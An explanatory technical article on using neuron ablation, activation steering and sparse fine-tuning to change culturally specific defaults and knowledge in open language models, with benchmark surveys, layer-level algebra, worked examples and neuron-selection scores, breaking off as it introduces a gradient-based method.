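# Sparse fine-tuning, activation steering and neuron ablation as ways to change culturally specific behaviour in AI models

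## Neurons, activations and what counts as culturally specific behaviour

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Much of what it writes depends on a culture, such as the dish it names for a festival, the conduct it calls polite, or the country whose tax rules it describes when a user mentions taxes. Users can influence this by wording a prompt differently, and developers can retrain the whole model. Researchers have also tried three more selective methods that change some of the model's internal numbers. These methods need access to those numbers, so most of the evidence comes from open models of about 7 to 27 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download.

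Neuron ablation switches off chosen neurons while the model runs, usually by setting their activations to zero. It doesn't change the model's stored weights, so removing the ablation restores the original behaviour.

Activation steering multiplies a direction, called the steering vector, by a number called the steering strength, and adds the result to the model's internal state during a run. It too leaves the stored weights unchanged.

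Sparse fine-tuning trains a model further by updating a small chosen subset of its existing weights and freezing the rest. The change applies to every later prompt.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, ablate neurons in models that take both images and text. They name steering and sparse fine-tuning as ways developers might later use such findings.

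### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them:

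$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention block adds, and $f^{(l)}$ is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network) block adds. The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, so the word "Japan" early in a question can affect the vector at its end. The MLP block works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next token of the answer.

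A model's weights are numbers set during training, and its activations are numbers it computes for each text. Ablation and steering change the activations, while sparse fine-tuning changes the weights.

Most recent models have a gated MLP block, with three weight matrices. The gate and up projections read the vector that enters the block, and the down projection writes the result back into the residual stream. A neuron is one hidden unit between reading and writing. It has one row of the gate matrix ($g_n$), one row of the up matrix ($u_n$) and one column of the down matrix ($d_n$). If $x$ is the incoming vector, the block's output is a sum over its neurons:

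$$f = \sum_n \phi(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)\,d_n$$

The products $g_n \cdot x$ and $u_n \cdot x$ are single numbers that measure how well the vector matches the gate row and the up row. The function $\phi$, often SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. With SiLU, if $g_n \cdot x$ is 3 and $u_n \cdot x$ is 2, the neuron adds about 5.7 times its column to the stream. If $g_n \cdot x$ is −5 instead, it adds only about −0.07 times the column.

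In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) follow an older interpretation of this arithmetic as a memory. The rows act as keys that match a pattern, and the column is the value that the match retrieves. The definition doesn't guarantee that a person could name the pattern.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in this sense. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) selects 1% of them, which is still 4,588 neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues also count units inside the attention blocks, so their totals cover slightly more than MLP neurons.

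### Knowledge, values and defaults

"Cultural behaviour" covers at least three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Knowledge means facts about a society, such as what people eat at a festival. Values and etiquette are what people there consider important or acceptable. A default is the country an answer is based on when the question doesn't name one.

Most tests deal with knowledge or values. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that most of the prominent ones treat culture as static facts or as attitudes that a survey can capture. A model's defaults, such as the variety of English it writes, fit neither description, yet users may encounter them more often than gaps in knowledge. *How Does "English (US)"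 Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models asked for plain English mostly write American English, and that a request for British English changes the wording but does not always remove the American forms.

Other defaults matter more, such as which country's institutions a model assumes. The audit *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) used prompts about institutions that named no country, and found that the country whose institutions the answer described varied with the language of the prompt. Unless told to give a single answer, the models often described several countries' arrangements or stayed generic. That instruction made them commit to one country more often but did not change the link between language and country. A test that accepts hedged answers will therefore miss part of the default.

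A model can also have the right knowledge and not use it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, which fits America. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. Veselovsky and colleagues use the term cultural localisation for answers that fit the user's culture, and they measure how much of it disappears when the prompt doesn't state the culture.

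*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found the same pattern with units of measurement. The models were given conversations containing hints about the user's background, which varied across ten countries. After one hint, they named the background correctly around 80% of the time, up from near zero, and with more hints they were almost always right. They chose the units the user would expect 30 to 60% of the time at first, and this rate rose much more slowly. Stating the background outright narrowed the gap for every model family except LLaMA, which apparently could not connect the background with the right units at all.

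That exception matters for interventions because pushing a model towards the right behaviour may be enough if it already has the relevant knowledge, but not if the knowledge is missing. *CultureForest* (2026) separates the two cases by first checking whether a model knows the norms that a question depends on. In a further condition, the prompt supplies those norms, so any remaining errors point to the model's reasoning.

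### The main tests

Many studies test knowledge of everyday life with *BLEnD*, by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024). It has 52,600 question-answer pairs in 13 languages about 16 countries and regions, built from templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The wrong options in its multiple-choice version are answers from other countries, so a model has to tell countries apart.

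*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions, each checked by five people from the place concerned. An easy version gives four options per question, and a hard version turns each option into a true-or-false question and gives credit only if all four answers are right. Chiu and colleagues found that a rule that ignores the question and picks the option whose wording is most similar to the country's name scores 40% on the easy version, where random guessing scores 25%. Studies that ablate neurons and then test the model with multiple-choice questions may therefore be disturbing word associations as well as knowledge.

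*CVQA*, by Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), is a set of 10,374 multiple-choice questions about images, such as what a dish in a photograph is called. The questions cover 30 countries and 31 languages, grouped into 39 country-language pairs.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on etiquette with 2,633 short stories based on norms from 75 countries. The model must judge whether a character's conduct is acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. In one story, a dinner guest empties his plate to show how much he liked the food, which breaks the dataset's Egyptian norm of leaving a little to show appreciation. The prompt gives either the country alone or the rule itself. Even when given the rule, the best models of 2024 scored below 82%, compared with more than 95% for people, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain their errors.

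*WorldValuesBench*, by Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), uses data from the World Values Survey, in which 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories were asked hundreds of questions. The model is given facts about a respondent, such as country and education, and predicts their answer to a question such as how important leisure is, on a scale from 1 to 4. This tests whether a model can predict other people's values, but not which values it expresses when no respondent is specified.

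### How to read the results

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It means little unless compared with the score from guessing, which is 25% with four options and 33% with NormAd's three labels. For WorldValuesBench, Yamamoto and colleagues score how close a prediction comes to the most common answer in a country, on a scale up to 100, where guessing gets about 50. Accuracy can also stay the same while answers change, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues therefore add a flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changed at all.

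Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Namazifard and Galke use perplexity to judge their ablations. A rise in perplexity on Persian texts about culture could come from damage to the model's grasp of the language or style rather than to its knowledge of Iran.

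Spillover is a change on inputs outside the intended target. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues test for it by switching off the neurons they selected for one culture and then asking the model about another. Zero spillover isn't always the right requirement, because a change aimed at one culture could reasonably affect another whose people give similar answers. When Myung and colleagues compared the answers people gave for BLEnD, those from Spain and Mexico overlapped heavily, as did those from Indonesia and its province West Java.

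A random control is the same intervention on equally many randomly chosen neurons or weights. It shows how much of an effect comes from damaging the model anywhere. One random draw is too few, and Yamamoto and colleagues used ten. Across the draws, accuracy on CulturalBench after random ablation had a standard deviation of 0.3 points in Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the 27-billion-parameter version it was 7.1 points, so a single draw could hide a real effect or suggest a false one.

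### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

Each of these experiments needs a label for the culture that a question or text belongs to. Yamamoto and colleagues use the countries and regions in BLEnD. Namazifard and Galke use six languages to represent six cultures. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues use the country-language pairs of CVQA, which are finer-grained, with separate sets for Indonesian, Javanese, Minangkabau and Sundanese within Indonesia alone. Veselovsky and colleagues treat language and culture as closely linked but acknowledge that language is a noisy proxy for culture.

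According to the survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), region is the usual demographic stand-in for culture, and the choice of other categories follows Western debates about diversity, so caste, for instance, gets little attention. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) argues that the field has never agreed on what modelling culture means. It describes culture as something people enact and argues that a collection of facts will mostly capture stereotypes. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark may look cross-cultural but cover only one narrow part of culture, such as trivia or answers to a values questionnaire.

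The data partly show how much disagreement a country label hides. For BLEnD, five people from each place answered every question, and the most popular answer got 3.16 votes on average. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five people agreed on an answer, which makes the answer key cleaner but removes whatever people in a country dispute. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. Participants agreed with one another least when the scene was set in their own country. This may be because insiders notice real diversity, or because people have a simpler picture of foreigners. In either case, agreement among outsiders is weak evidence of a shared norm.

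Scoring can hide more of the variation within a country. WorldValuesBench records respondents' education and whether they live in a town or the countryside, because answers vary with both. Yamamoto and colleagues give the model only the country and use the majority answer as the target. So when a study calls a neuron specific to Mexico, the claim is only that the neuron has some tie to the answers that a handful of Mexican annotators gave most often.

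### Removing, weakening and replacing

Suppose a user asks in French which number to ring in an emergency, and the model answers 911. If the aim is only to remove that behaviour, an intervention succeeds once 911 stops appearing, even if the model then refuses to answer or gives the Australian number. Replacing the default is harder, because the model has to give 112 to a user in France and still give 911 to someone writing in French from Montreal. The scoring method in *Location Not Found* (2026) can distinguish these outcomes. For questions that name no place, it records which places' answers a response presents as correct and lists the American answer separately.

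Ablation experiments mostly measure weakened knowledge, which is different again. Researchers switch off a set of neurons and check whether accuracy falls on questions about, say, Iran. A fall shows that the model needed those neurons to answer, but not that turning them up would improve the answers or make the model assume an Iranian user. For the pumpkin question, the aims conflict, because an ablation that erased the model's knowledge of green pumpkins would count as a success in locating knowledge about Japan but would leave the model with no alternative to orange.

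## What each intervention changes inside one layer

Because an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, simple algebra gives the exact effect of ablation, steering and training on it. Write $a_i(x)$ for the activation of neuron $i$, which is $\phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$, and $w_i$ for its output column, previously $d_n$. The earlier formula then shortens to

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

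The column $w_i$ is the same for every text, and only the activation, a single number, depends on the input. The formula leaves out biases, constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, because Llama-style models typically omit them (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026).

Ablating neuron $i$ sets $a_i(x)$ to zero, which changes the output by $-a_i(x)\,w_i$. The change is large on inputs where the neuron was very active and close to zero elsewhere. Steering adds the same shift, $\alpha v$, for every input $x$. Here $v$ is the steering vector, usually computed from the model's activations on contrasting prompts, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

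Training can change a neuron in two ways. Changing its output column by $\Delta w_i$ changes the output by $a_i(x)\,\Delta w_i$, which also scales with the activation but can point in any direction. Changing the gate or up row leaves the neuron writing along its old column, but alters which inputs it fires on and how strongly. Raising $g_i \cdot x$ from −5 to 3, the two values in the earlier SiLU example, would make a nearly silent neuron strongly active. When the activation and the column both change, the total is

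$$a_i(x)\,\Delta w_i + \Delta a_i(x)\,w_i + \Delta a_i(x)\,\Delta w_i$$

Ablating a neuron doesn't always weaken what it responds to. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and switching the neuron off when it is negative adds a positive multiple of its column. They also compared the rows and columns of neurons in 12 open models and found that many neurons write roughly along a direction they detect. These neurons mostly strengthen that direction in the early and middle layers, but tend more towards weakening it in later layers. Switching off a late neuron that responds to Iranian topics could therefore leave more of the "Iran" direction in the stream.

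### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token, the first pushing the answer towards 911 and the second towards 112. Real models don't have such simple coordinates. Suppose also that a neuron with the output column (1, 0.5) fires at 2.0 on a cultural input (a question in French about the emergency number) and at 0.1 on a neutral input (a request to sort a list). The neuron adds (2, 1) to the residual stream on the cultural input and (0.1, 0.05) on the neutral one.

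We can now compare ablating the neuron, retraining the column to (0, 1), and adding the constant vector (−2, −1), which exactly cancels the neuron's contribution on the cultural input.

| Intervention | What remains on the cultural input | What remains on the neutral input | Shift on the neutral input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0.1, 0.05) | none |
| Ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.1, −0.05) |
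| Steering by (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1.9, −0.95) | (−2, −1) |
| Column retrained to (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.05) |

Ablation and steering give the same result on the cultural input. On the neutral input, steering shifts the output by 20 times the neuron's own contribution, because the vector's length is unchanged but the neuron barely fires. Steering cancels the neuron's contribution exactly only when the neuron fires at 2.0. On another question about emergencies, where it fires at 1.0, the same vector overshoots and leaves (−1, −0.5).

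Only retraining replaces the neuron's effect with a new one, a push of 2 towards 112. A different steering vector, (−2, 1), would also give (0, 2) on the cultural input, but it would shift the output for the list-sorting request by the full (−2, 1), whereas retraining shifts it by (−0.1, 0.05).

Retraining the column affects every input that activates the neuron. If the neuron fires at 2.0 for a user in Montreal as well as for one in Paris, the retrained column pushes both answers towards 112, which is wrong in Montreal. To distinguish the two users, training would have to change the neuron's gate or up row, or use another neuron that responds differently to the two cities.

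The example also makes retraining look more targeted than it usually is, because it changes only one column. Real training usually changes many columns, including those of neurons that fire on almost everything, and the small shifts can add up. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic left a detectable bias in the activations of three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. This happened with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by learning a compact update to each weight matrix.

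During training, the column's gradient is $a_i(x)$ times the gradient at the block's output, so for the same output gradient, the French question moves the column 20 times as far as the list-sorting request does. Training on cultural text will therefore mostly change the columns of neurons that are active on it, even if nobody selects them in advance.

The division between activation and column is partly arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* describes how one can multiply a neuron's up row by any positive number and divide its output column by the same number without changing what the model computes. The example neuron could just as well fire at 4.0 with the column (0.5, 0.25). Ablating it would have the same effect as before, but one step of plain gradient descent on the column would change the output four times as much, because the column's gradient doubles and the doubled activation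 then multiplies the larger step. The rescaling also means that a high activation alone doesn't show that a neuron contributes much.

### Exact equivalences

Setting a neuron's output column to zero permanently ablates it. The neuron still fires, but its term in the sum is zero for every input, as it would be if its activation were set to zero on each run. Setting the up row to zero has the same effect. A developer can therefore save an ablated model as an ordinary set of weights.

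In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used both versions on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They set activations to zero to test neurons they had linked to particular facts, and set columns to zero to erase whole types of fact. Erasing 20 neurons linked to places of birth raised perplexity on prompts about them from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other types of fact rose only from 120.3 to 121.6. Erasing workplaces affected other facts more, raising perplexity by 141% on workplace prompts and 10% on other types of fact.

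Replacing facts was harder. The edit subtracted the vector of the old answer from the columns of about four neurons per fact and added eight times the vector of the new one. The model dropped its old answer in 48.5% of cases but gave the intended new one in 34.4%, so about 14% of edits removed the old answer without producing the new one. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

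The link between these neurons and facts is disputed. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the selection method on 20 prompts and found that zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The probability rose because those neurons' terms in the sum had been pushing the model towards function words such as "the".

The other exact equivalence is between steering and a bias change. Adding a constant vector $\alpha v$ at every token has the same effect as giving the MLP's down projection an extra bias of $\alpha v$. This holds whether the vector is added to the MLP's output or to the residual stream just after that output joins it, because both steps only add vectors.

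Within the layer, ablation is equivalent to steering along $w_i$ with a strength of $-a_i(x)$, and retraining a column is equivalent to steering along $\Delta w_i$ with a strength of $a_i(x)$. Ordinary steering differs from both because its strength does not depend on the input. Adding a steering vector to the columns of neurons that already fire on the right inputs could therefore make it more selective. *Steer2Edit* (2026) develops a method of this general kind, using steering vectors to edit individual weight components.

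### Where the equivalences fail

Some steering set-ups add the vector only at the tokens the model generates. A fixed bias can't reproduce this, because it acts on every token, including those in the user's prompt. Steering only the generated tokens leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, and attention in later layers uses those activations as the model writes.

The difference can matter even at the last layer, which has no attention layers after it. A model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, so a vector added only to the generated tokens comes too late to affect that word. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained constant vectors to make Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at mathematics. The last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without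 the vector, recovered about 75% of the vector's accuracy gain.

Normalisation can also make ablating a neuron do more than remove its contribution. Transformers keep their numbers in a manageable range by rescaling vectors, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Some models apply this to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Suppose the other neurons in the worked example together contribute (0, 3) on the cultural input. The block's output is then (2, 4), which RMSNorm turns into (0.63, 1.26), ignoring any learned scaling. Ablating the neuron leaves (0, 3), which becomes (0, 1.41). The ablation therefore raises the second number from 1.26 to 1.41, even though the neuron had been adding 1 to it before normalisation.

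In such a model, zeroing the column still has the same effect as ablating the neuron, because both happen before the rescaling. But adding a bias to the down projection is no longer the same as adding a fixed vector to the stream, because RMSNorm rescales the bias by a different amount for each input.

Even without that extra step, the next layer normalises the stream before using it. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm, which shows that normalisation removes the part of a small change to a vector that points along the vector itself, and divides the rest by the vector's root mean square. A steering vector therefore has about half the effect on the next layer's computation when the stream is twice as large. Sinii and colleagues found that the vectors they trained at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers, and traced the weakness to the normalisation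 at the input of layer 25.

An intervention's effects grow as they pass through later layers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) made changes of equal size to the activations of small Pythia models, a family of open research models. By the final layer, changes to an activation vector's direction had grown 24.8-fold and changes to its length 7.8-fold.

Adding the same vector to every token also produces shifts that differ between tokens in later layers. Sinii and colleagues measured how closely the shift on each token matched the average shift, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was at least 0.8 in the layer after the injection. It then fell in later layers, though it stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end of the network.

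Doubling the steering strength doubles the shift at the chosen layer, but it doesn't double the effect on the answer. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that, as the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Their experiments on eleven language models supported the theory's predictions. The factor of 20 in the worked example also applies to only one layer. If the right word is much more likely than the alternatives on the list-sorting request, the answer may not change.

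### A common formula for steering and training

Two papers from 2026 build on these relations to treat steering and weight updates as versions of one operation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the fact that the linear steps inside a transformer have the form $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix, $h$ the incoming vector and $b$ a bias. An intervention changes one or both:

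$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

The multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. Steering uses only $\Delta b$, LoRA uses a low-rank $\Delta W$, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can use both terms. For the down projection, $h$ is the list of neuron activations, so $\Delta W h$ is the sum of the terms $a_i(x)\,\Delta w_i$. In sparse fine-tuning of output columns, most columns of $\Delta W$ are zero. A developer can also adjust the strength of a trained update, as with a steering vector, by multiplying $\Delta W$ by any number after training.

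Xu and colleagues use this setting to compare methods on preference and utility. Each test query comes with two fixed answers, one that shows a target concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the tendency towards the concept, and utility is the ability to produce a valid answer of either kind. They assume that each answer's probability is the product of a utility, shared by the pair, and a preference, and that the two preferences add up to 1. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities therefore measures preference, and the sum of the two probabilities measures utility.

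Suppose a model gives "112" a probability of 0.03 and "911" a probability of 0.01. The ratio is 3 and the utility is 0.04. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.002 and 0.0002, the ratio rises to 10, but utility falls to 0.0022 because nearly all the probability has gone to other text. Utility is a strict measure because a correct answer in different words also counts as a loss.

The experiments tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. None of these was chosen to study culture. As the multiplier moved away from zero, preference changed almost linearly at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions. The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors, LoRA and direct updates to the down projection.

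To explain this, Xu and colleagues assume that normal activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in activation space, and that later layers handle a vector less reliably the further it is from that surface. They model the reliability for positive multipliers as

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

with separate constants for negative ones. Utility then follows $D(m)$ alone, while preference follows a straight line in $m$ multiplied by $D(m)$. In most settings the fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation. That is weaker support for the surface than it sounds, because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the data form a smooth curve. A different story about why strong interventions break a model could probably fit as well.

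On AxBench, where the concept score runs from 0 to 2, the unmodified Gemma model scored 0.48. A vector computed as the difference between average activations raised the score to 1.16, a vector trained on examples raised it to 1.70, and a down-projection matrix trained the same way raised it to 1.66. With a training objective designed to protect utility as well as raise preference, both the vector and the matrix reached 1.85. In this test, training the intervention mattered more than whether it was a vector or a matrix, although each concept had only eight test items.

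These results don't settle the issue in the worked example, because the tests include only queries on which the intervention is supposed to act. A vector that also disturbs unrelated requests would not score any lower. The trained matrices were in the down projection and the vectors in the residual stream, so the two also differ in location in models that normalise the MLP's output.

### Steering that depends on the input

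In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use "steering" more broadly, to mean any learned change to activations. The change can be a constant vector, or it can come from an adapter, a small network that computes a different shift for each input. They take full fine-tuning as the standard and look for where such a change could best imitate it.

Their derivation compares a small change $\delta$ to the vector entering a gated MLP with small changes to the MLP's weights, and keeps only the first-order terms. In the notation used here, the change in output from steering is

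$$\sum_i \big[\phi'(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)(g_i \cdot \delta) + \phi(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot \delta)\big]\,w_i$$

and the change from training is

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,\Delta w_i + \sum_i \big[\phi'(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)(\Delta g_i \cdot x) + \phi(g_i \cdot x)(\Delta u_i \cdot x)\big]\,w_i$$

The bracketed expressions have the same form, except that one contains the changed input and the other contains the changed rows. But $\Delta g_i \cdot x$ varies with the input, so a constant $\delta$ can't match it in general. The first sum in the training formula, which comes from changing the output columns, has no counterpart in the steering formula. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering should come after the MLP, where it can add that term directly.

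That leaves two possible places, the MLP's own output or the residual stream after the whole block, where the MLP's output has been added. A constant vector has the same effect in either place, but an adapter's effect can differ because it can respond only to the information present where it sits. An adapter at the MLP's output can use only what the MLP produced, while one after the whole block can also use what attention and earlier layers added to the stream. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP in a Llama model accounted for only about 40 to 70% of the size of the block's output, depending on the layer.

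They claim on this basis that steering after the whole block can express more than steering at the MLP's output. In the extreme case where the down projection is all zeros, the MLP outputs zero for every text, so an adapter there can only add a constant, while an adapter after the whole block can still vary its output with the input. They also prove that a linear adapter after the block can copy any linear adapter at the MLP's output, provided that the MLP's outputs and the rest of the stream occupy subspaces that share only the zero vector. They acknowledge that this condition is strong and usually fails. When it fails, the copy is only approximate, and it is more accurate if the MLP maps similar inputs to similar outputs.

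Changing the MLP's output can also do things that a linear adapter after the block cannot. Suppose the stream holds a single number $x$, and the MLP outputs $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The block adds this output to the stream, so it turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as it is. Doubling the MLP's output would give 3 and −1. A linear adapter after the block can only multiply the combined number, so if it turns 2 into 3, it also turns −1 into −1.5. Adila and colleagues use a similar example to show that fine-tuning can do things their own form of steering cannot, and it applies equally to an adapter at the MLP's output. The claim of greater expressive power is therefore right for some models and inputs, but not in general.

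In experiments on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, adapters after every block came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. The six benchmarks covered reading, common sense, science, mathematics and nested list operations. ReFT, an older method, fell short by 2.8 to 10.9 points. ReFT also acts on the residual stream, so location can't explain that gap. Adila and colleagues accept that their results don't fully separate the effect of where to intervene from the effect of how. They measured accuracy on the trained tasks and did not study side effects broadly.

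One comparison relevant to the worked example is between a single constant vector per layer and the smallest adapter, which scales one direction according to the input. With the constant vector, the average shortfall against full fine-tuning ranged from 1.7 to 4.7 points across the four models. The adapter had a smaller shortfall in three of them. It cut the shortfall from 4.7 to 1.5 points in Gemma 3 1B and from 1.7 to 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.2 1B, its shortfall was slightly larger, at 2.8 points compared with 2.6.

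## How neurons linked to a culture are found

Ablation and sparse fine-tuning both begin by choosing neurons, and even a small open model has hundreds of thousands. Most studies compare how often each neuron is active on text about one culture and on text about others. Yamamoto and colleagues instead estimate how much each neuron contributes to answering cultural questions correctly. The two methods have identified neurons in different parts of the network, and no experiment has yet shown why.

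### Counting how often a neuron fires

The counting methods look only at a neuron's gate. A neuron counts as firing on a token if its gate output, $\phi(g_n \cdot x)$, is above zero. With SiLU, that happens whenever $g_n \cdot x$ is above zero. The firing rate of neuron $n$ for culture $c$ is

$$F_n^c = \frac{\text{tokens from culture } c \text{ on which neuron } n \text{ fires}}{\text{all tokens from culture } c}$$

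Ranking neurons by firing rate alone favours those that fire on almost everything. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced a measure of selectivity, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), to find neurons tied to particular languages. It rescales a neuron's firing rates so that they add up to 1, and then takes their entropy:

$$p_n^c = \frac{F_n^c}{\sum_{c'} F_n^{c'}}, \qquad H_n = -\sum_c p_n^c \ln p_n^c$$

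The entropy is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language and highest for one that fires equally often in all of them. Namazifard and Galke apply the same formula to texts grouped by culture and call the result culture activation probability entropy (CAPE). With each measure, they keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Entropy depends only on the proportions between firing rates, so a neuron that rarely fires can score as well as one that fires often. LAPE therefore also requires the firing rate to exceed a threshold in at least one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer variant that subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy, which ranks neurons that fire often higher.

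Nor does the entropy show which culture a neuron is linked to. In their study of vision-language models, Zhao and colleagues compare it with two scores that do. Mean activation difference (MAD), in their version, is the distance between a neuron's firing rate for one culture and its average rate over all cultures:

$$\text{MAD}_n^c = \left|F_n^c - \bar{F}_n\right|$$

Their own score, the contrastive activation margin (ConAct), is the gap between the neuron's highest and second-highest firing rates:

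$$\text{ConAct}_n = F_n^{(1)} - F_n^{(2)}$$

The margin counts only for the culture with the highest rate, and the neuron drops out of the rankings for all the others.

Suppose we measure three neurons on texts about Mexico, Spain and Iran.

| Neuron | Firing rates (Mexico, Spain, Iran) | Entropy | MAD (Mexico, Spain, Iran) | ConAct margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.37, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.55 |
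| B | 0.60, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.006, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.51 | 0.004, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.0055 |

A and B tie for Mexico on firing rate alone. Entropy ranks A ahead of B but can't distinguish A from C, which fires on only six Mexican tokens in a thousand. MAD also ranks A first for Mexico, but it ranks B first for Iran because B's firing rate on Iranian text is close to zero, far from its average. ConAct ranks A far above B and C for Mexico and selects none of them for Iran.

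ConAct also gives neuron B a margin close to zero because it fires for both Mexico and Spain, even though it may respond to something the two cultures share. If we pooled the two countries into one group with equal amounts of text, B's firing rate for the group would be 0.575 and its margin 0.525. Whether a neuron counts as culture-specific therefore depends on which cultures are compared and how they are grouped. Zhao and colleagues pool some cultures, including all the Spanish-speaking countries in CVQA.

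ConAct is designed for models in which neurons' firing rates vary a lot across cultures. In such neurons, a firing rate far from the average could reflect general variability rather than a link to one culture. The standard deviation of the firing rate across cultures was larger than its mean for 12.3% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 9.6% in Pangea 7B, but only 0.03% in LLaVA 1.6 7B.

None of these scores takes into account how strongly a neuron fires. Imagine a neuron whose gate output is always between 1 and 2 on Persian text and always between 3 and 4 on German text. It separates the two languages perfectly, yet it fires on every token of both. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* handles such cases by comparing the full range of gate outputs in each pair of languages. If $\rho_n^k(v)$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ with a gate output near $v$, the overlap between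 languages $k$ and $k'$ is

$$O_n^{k,k'} = \int \min\big(\rho_n^k(v),\,\rho_n^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values, as in the example. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least. It selects the neuron if no language in one group overlaps much with any language in the other.

The difference was clearest for English in Llama 3.1 8B. Intervening on the English neurons selected by overlap measurably damaged the model's predictions of English text, while intervening on those selected by entropy did not. Some of the neurons selected by overlap differed between languages only in their negative activations, which a count of positive activations can't detect. The neurons linked to Chinese were more like neuron B, as 93% of them were also linked to at least one other language, most often Japanese. The experiments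 covered only languages, so it is unknown whether overlap would also find better culture neurons.

### Estimating what a neuron contributes to an answer

Yamamoto and colleagues also object to firing rates because a sentence about Iranian culture may contain only one or two words related to culture, whereas nearly every token of a Persian sentence is recognisably Persian. A neuron that fires only on the word "Nowruz" in a 20-token sentence has a firing rate of 0.05. Their method, CULNIG (culture neuron identification pipeline with gradient-based scoring), therefore measures a neuron's effect on the answer to a question.

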